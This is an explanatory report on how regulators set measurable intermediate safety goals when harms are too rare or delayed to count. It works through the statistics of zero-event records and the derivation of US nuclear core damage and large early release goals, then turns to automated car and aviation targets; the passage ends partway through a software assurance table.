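# Intermediate Safety Goals for Harms That Cannot Be Measured: From Risk Regulation to Frontier AI

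## Why do regulators set intermediate goals?

A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a power plant is safe enough to run, but cannot judge this from the plant's accident record. Only a few reactor accidents have released large amounts of radiation since the first power stations opened in the 1950s, and they happened in plants of very different designs. Waiting for more accidents would take decades, and those accidents would harm people's health. Regulators therefore set a limit on an earlier step that engineers can estimate, such as how often the fuel in a reactor's core would overheat and melt (the core damage frequency).

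A limit of this kind is an intermediate safety goal. Regulators of aircraft, drinking water, food and medicines also use such goals. Some AI developers now follow similar reasoning when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise further safeguards.

The target harm is the outcome that a rule exists to prevent, such as deaths from reactor accidents. A proxy is a measurable quantity that regulators use in its place. The National Research Council's *Performance Metrics for the Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (2013), a review of US defences against smuggled nuclear material, accepts an indirect measure as a proxy if it is strongly related to the objective, and warns agencies against avoiding proxies on principle. The intermediate goal is the level of the proxy that a regulator or developer requires, or at which it must act. The goal is usually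 based on a tolerable risk, which is the rate of the target harm that the regulator has decided to accept as an upper bound or aim. The margin is the deliberate gap between the intermediate goal and the level at which the harm would become intolerable. A precursor is a countable event that completes part of the path to a harm that people cannot count. For example, a reactor has had a precursor if it loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators but keeps its core cool.

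### Five reasons why nobody can observe the rate

The harm may be too rare to measure, as with a reactor accident that kills members of the public. It may come late, as with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos that typically appears decades after a worker breathed in the fibres. Its cause may be impossible to identify. For example, a person with a stomach infection can seldom tell whether it came from tap water, a meal or a relative. An adversary may adapt, as when smugglers learn that one port scans its containers and ship through another. And the experiment that would measure the rate of harm may be unethical, for instance if it required infecting volunteers with a lethal virus that has no treatment.

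With enough observation, regulators could eventually measure harms that are rare or delayed. More observation helps much less with attribution, because recording more stomach infections from unknown sources doesn't identify those sources. When an adversary causes the harm, older data may lose their value while new data are still being collected. For rare harms, a regulator can use simple statistics to calculate how much observation is needed.

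### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, and that it never happens. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make the record very surprising, so the useful quantity is the largest p that remains believable. With 5% as the cut-off for "too surprising":

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

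p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

By the rule of three, if n trials pass without an event, the upper 95% confidence bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without an event, enough that three events would be expected if the rate were p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with zero deaths, for series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is less accurate for smaller series. With ten patients, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

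The bound is often disappointingly high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example in which a contrast agent for X-ray images causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no such reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent.

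The harms that concern safety regulators require much more data. One reactor running for one year makes one reactor-year. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years needs about 30,000 reactor-years without it, which would take a country with 100 reactors 300 years. For a failure with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, the same confidence requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. Both calculations also assume a constant rate, but real plants and aircraft age, and their operators modify them.

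A Bayesian statistician would rightly object that the rule of three ignores what people knew beforehand. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, doctors start from the belief that the new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and the upper 95% figure from the same 167 patients falls to 0.11%. That improvement comes from the prior belief, which was based on long experience with a similar product. Someone assessing a new kind of machine may have no such experience. Supposedly neutral priors don't solve this problem, because Winkler and colleagues show that the usual candidates give very different answers when the count is zero.

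The same paper warns that a "conservative" number can produce an optimistic result when someone uses it in a longer calculation. A screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when one author's newborn daughter became the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the rate of false alarms, and 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. The pessimistic figure for the test therefore gave an optimistic figure for the child.

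### Two classic statements of the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test flight software. Their example was a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single test unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Ten thousand units running side by side would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

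They also examined shortcuts such as reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove its bugs, and then extend the curve. In one data set, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over the first six bugs. The fitted curve reaches the required level only after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

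Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes. Suppose that joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and the engineers would then credit the system with a failure rate some 300 times lower than the true one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. Experiments can reveal such dependence in fairly unreliable software, but they can't rule it out in very reliable software because joint failures are too rare to observe. The same problem arises in any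 technology when people multiply several observable probabilities to estimate one that is too small to observe.

Other specialists reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood wrote that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

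*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, brought the same arithmetic into the public debate about automated cars. It started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Any death along the way would raise the required mileage. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to test because there would be fewer deaths to count.

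In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list message from Lorenzo Strigini, who agreed with the conclusion but noted that it holds only under two conditions. Accident-free driving must be the only evidence, and neither the car nor the way people use it may change while that evidence is collected. The second condition is a problem for software that its makers keep updating, because, strictly, the count of accident-free driving has to restart after every change that affects safety.

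Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but Clubic reports that it is still too few to isolate fatal crashes in the company's statistics. RAND's figure is enough only if nobody dies; by the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Driving conditions also changed along the way, as Waymo (2026) describes expanding into more complex surroundings such as airports. The company's results for serious crashes are much firmer. Over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, or roughly three instead of fifty.

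### From activity to harm

The contrast between deaths and serious crashes suggests measuring something more frequent, but the type of measure matters. US government guidance, which the National Research Council adopted, distinguishes four types. An input measure records the resources that a programme consumes, which for a robotaxi company might be the safety budget. A process measure records how well a procedure works, for example by the share of software releases that pass review at the first attempt. An output measure records the level of activity or product, such as the miles of test driving. An outcome measure records progress towards the intended result, for example by the number of injuries per mile.

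Inputs, processes and outputs are easy to count, but they can all improve while the danger stays the same. The committee found this weakness in the plan for detecting smuggled nuclear material, which mostly set goals for processes and outputs. It judged that no further metrics built on that plan could show how effective the whole system was, and it preferred outcome measures. One example in the committee's definitions is the percentage of planned radiation monitors in place at seaports. An agency could reach 100% and still not know how likely it was to catch a smuggler. But when a harm is very rare, the number of times it occurs is zero year after year, in safe systems and in many unsafe ones. Regulators set intermediate goals to get close to the outcome while still having something to count.

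The general pattern is a chain:

activity → intermediate event → target harm

Driving leads to crashes, and some crashes kill. Running a reactor can lead to core damage, and some core damage leads to deaths outside the plant. If every path to the harm passes through the intermediate event, then

rate of harm = rate of the intermediate event × conditional probability of harm,

where the conditional probability of harm is the probability that the target harm follows once the intermediate event has happened. (If some paths bypass the event, the regulator has to add them separately.) A goal follows by division: take the tolerable risk, divide by the conditional probability, and divide again by whatever factor the regulator wants as a margin.

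According to the RAND figures, American drivers have 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for about every 174 reported crashes. If a regulator tolerates the human death rate and wants a twofold margin, it could set the goal for automated cars at half the human crash rate, or 95 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet could demonstrate this with about 3.2 million crash-free miles, compared with 275 million death-free miles to demonstrate the human death rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made essentially this proposal within days of the RAND report. He argued that testers should count crashes because seat belts and air bags, which keep many crashes from killing anyone, will also be in automated cars. He estimated that it would take about a million miles to show that the cars match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock themselves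 accepted that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, provided the cars performed perfectly.

An intermediate goal makes measurement much easier, but the regulator must then justify two inferences, one from the measurement to the intermediate event and another from that event to the harm.

Recorded crashes reflect real crashes differently for automated cars and human drivers. US operators of automated cars must report any contact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does, whereas most human crash data come from police files. Waymo cites official estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A raw comparison of the two counts would therefore be meaningless, so the company adjusts the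 human figure for injury crashes upwards. That adjustment is a judgement by an interested party, which makes outside checks valuable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of US car insurers, examined about 50 million of the fleet's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Even so, the institute's president called current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

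The link from crashes to deaths is harder to defend. The figure of one death per 174 crashes comes from human drivers, and automated cars have a different mix of crashes. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Front-to-rear collisions therefore make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. If those collisions kill less often than crashes at intersections, the human ratio overstates the danger. If automated cars bring new kinds of crash, such as crashes caused by the cyberattacks that Kalra and Paddock mention, the ratio could be far too low. There are still too few deaths in crashes involving automated cars to measure their ratio directly.

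## How did nuclear regulators turn a health goal into a reactor goal?

Road statistics show how often a crash kills someone, but nuclear power has no comparable statistics. Regulators therefore had to calculate both how often a reactor would suffer core damage and how likely that damage would be to kill someone living nearby. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was responsible for this. The law required it to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress never defined the term.

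For years the NRC and its predecessor approved plants without stating how much risk they were accepting. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history, no method for calculating the risk of a light-water reactor (the common type, cooled by ordinary water) existed until 1975. Regulatory staff had already suggested in 1973 that a serious accident, defined by the radiation dose to people nearby, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of technical advisers, proposed the same limit for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

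In 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy, and in 1980 the advisory committee produced a set of trial goals. They limited how often fuel could melt and how much risk a plant could impose on its closest neighbours and on society. Each limit had an upper value that no plant should exceed and a lower value to aim for.

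### The health objectives of 1986

The Commission adopted its final policy in 1986. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes the policy and the calculations that followed from it. The paper comes from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors and had a stake in how the NRC would later use these numbers.

The policy starts with two goals in words. Living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life and health, and nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity. Two quantitative health objectives give these goals a scale:

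- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

A prompt death follows soon after a very large dose of radiation, while a cancer may take decades to appear. The NRC has traditionally used 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 2,000) for an American's risk of accidental death and 2 × 10⁻³ (one in 500) for the risk of fatal cancer. The limits are therefore:

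prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 2 million

fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in 500,000

In a town of 10,000 people next to a plant, about 20 residents would die of cancer every year even without the plant. The second objective allows the plant to add one cancer death every 50 years. No health department could detect that increase, because the ordinary count varies by several deaths from year to year.

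The Commission chose the figure of 0.1% by judgement. It considered this small enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern, but added that a plant exceeding it would not necessarily pose a significant risk. It also insisted that it would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as routine. In this report's terms, the objectives are a tolerable risk, and specifically an aim. The NRC used them to inform decisions, but no plant had to prove it met them to get a licence.

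### Calculating accidents that have not happened

To compare a plant with these objectives, engineers need a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways the plant could fail with an estimated frequency for each. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, often cited as WASH-1400, introduced the method to reactors in 1975. Engineers divide such an assessment into three levels.

Level 1 ends at core damage. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails. Each resulting chain of events is an accident sequence. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, both emergency generators fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one of every ten cases. The frequency of this sequence is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or once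 in 200,000 years. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage.

Analysts can estimate most of these inputs from experience, because pumps and generators fail fairly often. The chance that several fail together is harder to estimate. If two generators each fail to start one time in 50 and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in 2,500. But a flood or a batch of bad fuel can disable both at once, so risk analysts have to add such shared causes to their models by hand. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in software that takes a vote among several versions of a program.

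Level 2 starts with damaged fuel inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. It estimates how often the containment would fail, how much radioactive material would escape and how soon. For each release, Level 3 then models the weather, the evacuation, the doses people receive and the resulting deaths.

Only a Level 3 assessment can be compared directly with the health objectives. It requires the most work, and its last steps depend on things the plant's owner doesn't control, such as the wind and the local roads. With an intermediate goal, the analysis can stop earlier, at Level 1 or partway through Level 2, but somebody has to decide in advance how deadly core damage or a release would be.

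### Deriving the two goals

The NRC's staff took that information from a Level 3 study of the Surry plant in Virginia. For each sequence the study gave a frequency and a conditional probability of harm, which here is the chance that a given neighbour dies if that sequence happens. The risk of prompt death is the sum over all sequences:

risk = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_N f_N

where f is the frequency of a sequence and c its conditional probability. The sum has many terms, and they differ from plant to plant. To simplify it, the staff replaced every c with the highest one, c_max. No term becomes smaller, so

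risk ≤ c_max × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) = c_max × total frequency.

If a plant keeps its total frequency below the health limit divided by c_max, it must also meet the health limit.

For prompt deaths, the relevant intermediate event is a large early release, meaning that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. For cancer it is core damage itself. With White's figures, the divisions are:

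| | Large early release frequency | Core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Health limit, per person per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (prompt death) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (fatal cancer) |
| Highest conditional probability used | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Limit divided by probability | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Goal after rounding down | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Average conditional probability above which the goal fails | 0.05 | 0.02 |

So a plant should have a large early release less than once in 100,000 years and core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The last row gives the reverse calculation. A plant exactly at the first goal exceeds the health limit only if its large early releases would have, on average, more than a 5% chance of killing a given neighbour. For fatal cancer from core damage, the threshold is 2%. Rounding left a margin of a factor of 1.67 for prompt deaths and 5 for cancer.

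White says the staff assumed that a single sequence dominates the risk, and objects that none did at Surry, where the largest contributor accounted for 24% of the risk of prompt death. He is right about Surry, but the inequality holds whether one sequence dominates or fifty contribute equally. Dominance affects only how far the bound is above the true risk. The seven sequences he lists individually have a frequency-weighted average conditional probability of about 0.011. A plant with the same mix of accidents and a total frequency of 10⁻⁵ would therefore have less than a quarter of the permitted risk. Surry's own estimated risk of prompt death was about one-thirtieth of the limit.

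The slack is larger for cancer. The conditional probability of 0.004 comes from an accident sequence that the study estimated would occur about once in 1.5 billion years and that contributed 0.2% of the plant's cancer risk. The derivation treats every case of core damage like that sequence, with a failed containment and an unmitigated release. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, part of the core melted but the containment held.

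The other calculation is flawed because it leaves out a Surry sequence whose conditional probability of prompt death was 0.034, higher than the 0.03 that the staff used. The staff had taken the highest value among early releases, and the study did not label this sequence as early. Dividing by 0.034 instead gives 1.47 × 10⁻⁵, so a goal of 10⁻⁵ still covers the higher value. But a limit on early releases doesn't restrict a release that counts as late. This sequence accounted for 24% of Surry's risk of prompt death. That amount was less than 1% of the health limit, but a plant with more such accidents could meet the goal and still have a risk that the goal doesn't count, which a regulator would have to add separately.

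Before the NRC adopted large early release frequency, its staff had combined the core damage goal with a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year on all large releases and a requirement that the containment fail in fewer than one in ten cases of core damage. A plant that just met the core damage goal and the containment requirement would have large releases at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the limit. A paper on the NRC's website explains that later work found core damage and large early release to be the right stand-ins for the health objectives at operating reactors. The NRC built them into its 1998 guide on risk-informed decisions, which treats the calculated risk as one consideration alongside safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

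The core damage goal predates the Surry calculation. The advisory committee proposed 10⁻⁴ for large-scale fuel melting in 1980 and wanted a separate limit on releases after a melt. According to the NRC's history, the committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Surry calculation later showed that 10⁻⁴ was strict enough to protect neighbours from cancer, with a fivefold margin.

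### What the goals take for granted

The death rates behind the objectives date from the 1970s, when car crashes caused about half of accidental deaths. White reports that by 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, largely because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Taken literally, the policy would let a nuclear plant become slightly more dangerous because more Americans die of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong among the accidents to which, in the policy's words, people are "generally exposed".

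He also considers a cancer rate of 1.5 to 2 × 10⁻³ conservative because it covers every population group. This seems backwards, because a higher background rate produces a looser limit. The protective choice is the lowest group rate, which in his data is 9.15 × 10⁻⁴, for Asian and Pacific Islander Americans. The practical effect is small, because the core damage calculation with that rate gives a limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which the goal of 10⁻⁴ still satisfies.

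The Surry study's reliance on a single plant matters more. It modelled one reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts, and two of the plant's features could use up the margin for prompt deaths.

The goals apply to each reactor, but a neighbour faces the risk from every reactor on the site. With a conditional probability of 0.03, one reactor at the large early release goal contributes a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Two contribute 6 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the cancer calculation, a site could have up to five reactors without exceeding the cancer limit.

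The other is size, because a more powerful reactor contains more radioactive material. If the conditional probability of prompt death grew in proportion to power, it would reach 0.05 at about 4,070 megawatts, and the largest modern reactors exceed that. Proportional growth is a crude assumption, because a dose below a certain level causes no prompt deaths and sites differ in weather and population. Still, White's statement that the assumptions are "bounding for large light water reactors" needs more evidence than one mid-sized plant provides.

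For very small reactors the same numbers are far too strict, at least as a guard against radiation deaths. White's example is a 5-megawatt microreactor, nearly 500 times less powerful than Surry. Scaling the cancer probability down in proportion and repeating the division would allow core damage once every four years. Nobody would license or buy such a reactor, which suggests that the core damage goal has always done more than protect neighbours from cancer. It also protects the owner's investment and the public's confidence, which the health objectives don't cover.

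For some designs, "core damage" has little meaning. A molten-salt reactor can run on fuel that is already liquid. Other designs use fuel in small coated particles that retain most of the radioactive material themselves, so a release doesn't require the core to fail and then the building. In *Non-CDF/LRF Metrics and Advanced Reactors*, a presentation from the US power industry's research institute EPRI, Ferrante (2026) concludes that the two measures work well for today's light-water reactors and asks how well they would suit other designs.

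### Have reactors melted more often than predicted?

A limit on core damage frequency protects people only if the calculated frequency is about right. Critics of the method point out that five commercial power reactors have had major core melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the goal. Adding smaller meltdowns in early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, raises the rate further.

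How surprising this is depends on whether we count reactors or accidents. If the true frequency were 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, we would expect two melts in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of five or more would be about 5%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If we count those as one accident, the total falls from five to three. The chance of three or more is 32%, so by this count the record is compatible with the goal.

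It is less compatible with many plants' own assessments, which predict a few cases of core damage in 100,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 2%, so the critics have a better case against the predictions than against the goal.

Defenders of the method reply that a world average combines very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had an unstable design and no Western-style containment. Fukushima's owner had underestimated how high a tsunami could be, and plants elsewhere have since added emergency equipment. American reactors have had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, but one event is very weak evidence about a rate. Even if they met the goal exactly, they would have a 39% chance of at least one such melt over that period.

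The reply has some merit, but it can excuse too much. Engineers fix the flaw that caused each accident, so an analyst who excludes every accident whose cause has been found and fixed will always get a clean record. That record does not show how many undiscovered flaws could cause accidents in the next decade. Fukushima illustrates this problem for risk assessment, which adds up the risks from a list of accident sequences. If analysts omit a flood or greatly underestimate its probability, it adds almost nothing to the total, however thorough the rest of their work.

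Near misses provide more data than core melts do. In 1979 the NRC started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which examines reports of equipment failures and other incidents at American plants. For each incident, analysts enter what went wrong into the plant's risk model as a certainty and recalculate the probability of core damage, which is called the conditional probability. For example, a plant might lose outside power and one of its two generators. If the remaining generator fails one time in 50 and the crew would fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The programme counts an incident as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

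An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 shows why this is useful. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel and left only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The lining held, so a list of accidents would not include the incident, but the programme rated it as a significant precursor.

Analysts can also add up the conditional probabilities for a whole fleet. If the precursors at a hundred reactors had conditional probabilities totaling 0.004 in one year, that would correspond to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which analysts could compare with the plants' predictions. The comparison tests how often accidents begin and how far they get. It tests the remaining steps much less, because the probabilities for those steps come from the same models being checked. The sum also leaves out any kind of accident that has never begun at a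 plant.

### Part 53 and the end of fixed numbers

Until recently, these weaknesses had limited consequences for licensing because American reactors had to satisfy hundreds of detailed rules about their design and operation, and the risk goals were a further check. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that would suit any type of reactor, which became Part 53 of the NRC's regulations. The framework could not rely mainly on detailed rules for water-cooled plants to show that a reactor was safe, so it had to rely more on a measure of total risk.

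The NRC's staff proposed making the 1986 health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. Because the objectives are stated in terms of deaths, they apply to any reactor technology. All four commissioners rejected the idea, and in March 2024 they ordered a rewrite. According to White, Commissioner Caputo cited earlier advice from the agency's staff and advisory committee to use the objectives to gauge safety but not as a formal criterion. Chair Hanson thought that they might prove "unnecessarily inflexible" as the only standard. White adds that proving compliance would have forced every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where a simpler analysis could show that a reactor was safe. His own organisation had asked the NRC to replace the objectives, so the decision he describes was in its favour.

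The commissioners asked instead for a "comprehensive plant risk metric" that would approximate the total risk from a facility and be one requirement among several. The NRC published a new proposal in October 2024 and received 915 comments in 152 submissions (NRC, 2026). One commenter, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), asked the agency to accept qualitative as well as quantitative metrics and said the metric should not be the only test of safety. The NRC affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Applicants may use the new rule or stay with the older ones.

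The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* covers the events that a licence has to consider, except for the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be built to withstand, which have their own criteria. An applicant must show that the plant's equipment, staff and programmes can cope with the events it covers, with defence in depth. The applicant's risk analysis must also include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "associated risk performance objectives". The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety".

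Under Section 53.220, the applicant proposes a measure and a level for it, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. This procedure replaces the fixed numbers, so the section contains no frequency, limit on deaths or list of approved metrics. An applicant with a conventional reactor could presumably still propose core damage and large early release frequency. Commissioner Wright's vote listed both as possible choices, along with the health objectives. The designer of a microreactor might propose the frequency of a release above a certain dose at the site fence.

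The NRC plans to give more specific instructions in a guide. It announced a draft, DG-1443, on 20 August 2026 and invited comments until 21 September. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes approaches that the staff would accept for developing both the metrics and the objectives. Such guides aren't binding, so applicants can use another approach if they persuade the NRC that it meets the rule.

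The microreactor example is a good argument for this flexibility, because a number derived from Surry has almost no bearing on such a reactor. But the new procedure is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can redo the two divisions based on the Surry study and see which conditional probability would make a goal fail. Under Part 53, each applicant has to supply the equivalent of the 0.03 and the 0.004 for a design with little or no operating history, and outsiders would have to check each applicant's numbers separately. If an applicant used a qualitative metric, they would have no such number to check.

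The NRC could also treat reactors inconsistently. White himself criticises early case-by-case licensing, which he considers flexible but slow and unpredictable. He warned in 2024 that the proposed rule left it unclear whether the NRC's staff, managers and commissioners agreed on what makes a metric sound. A good guide could settle much of this, but without one, decisions about tolerable risk that the Commission once made in a public policy would move into individual licence reviews.

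The older rules may move in the same direction. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing. According to NRC slides, it would let applicants replace specific acceptance criteria with risk-informed ones if they keep the same level of safety. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped to have a final version before the Commission around the end of the year. But some of the conservatism in the derivation from the Surry study was necessary. A second reactor on the same site is enough to use up the margin of 1.67 for prompt deaths, even though that margin looks like a rounding convenience.

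## How do aviation, drinking-water and food regulators set measurable targets?

The Surry study estimated how often core damage or a large release would kill someone living nearby, which allowed the NRC to derive its reactor goals. Regulators of aircraft, tap water and poultry made similar calculations but were missing different numbers. Aircraft regulators didn't know how many ways an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically, so they assumed a round number. Water regulators couldn't measure a dangerous parasite in treated water, so they regulated the treatment. US poultry inspectors had a proxy they could measure easily, but people kept falling ill at the same rate even as the proxy improved.

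### One failure in a billion flight hours

British regulators worked out the best-known number in aviation safety while certifying Concorde and, soon afterwards, other aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration guide for aircraft makers, gives the history in an appendix. The regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All the systems on an aircraft together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

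To check that limit, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 0.1 due to systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, that one or more broken parts can produce. The FAA calls it catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The conditional probability of harm is therefore close to one by definition, so the derivation avoids the hardest part of the nuclear calculation. Its weak point is the assumed number of conditions, 100, which Sassofia (2024), a training company, describes as arbitrary. An aircraft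 with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA also accepts a calculated value of up to three times 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" the limit. However, a real design probably has many conditions far less likely than the limit allows.

The rule of three implies that nobody could fly long enough to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers measure the parts instead. The FAA accepts a backup valve that can fail unnoticed if its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1/1,000. A valve that fails once in a million hours just meets this limit if mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. If the main valve also fails once in a million hours, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Tests and maintenance records can support both valves' failure rates.

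The multiplication is valid only if the two valves fail independently. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of whether a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance mistake could disable both. It also bans designs in which a single failure would lead to a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability of that failure is low. It allows narrow exceptions, for instance where the failure is physically implausible.

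According to the FAA, the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and a design calculated to meet 10⁻⁹ still doesn't comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde values because it judges the resulting aircraft acceptably safe. Fatal airliner accidents are now several times rarer than one per million flight hours. But those aircraft also benefited from the ban on single failures and from better engines, training and air traffic control, so we can't tell from their record how much the number contributed.

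### Software without a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out the way a valve does. It fails when a flight produces conditions that expose a design mistake. A failure rate for software would have to describe how often those conditions arise, but engineers who knew the conditions would correct the mistake. Testing every case instead may be impossible for complex systems, according to the FAA, because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in.

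It accepts "development assurance" instead, meaning evidence that the makers specified, wrote and checked the software with a rigour that matches the harm it could do. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels:

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
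| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (no proof needed) | D | 26 |
| None | none | E | 0 |

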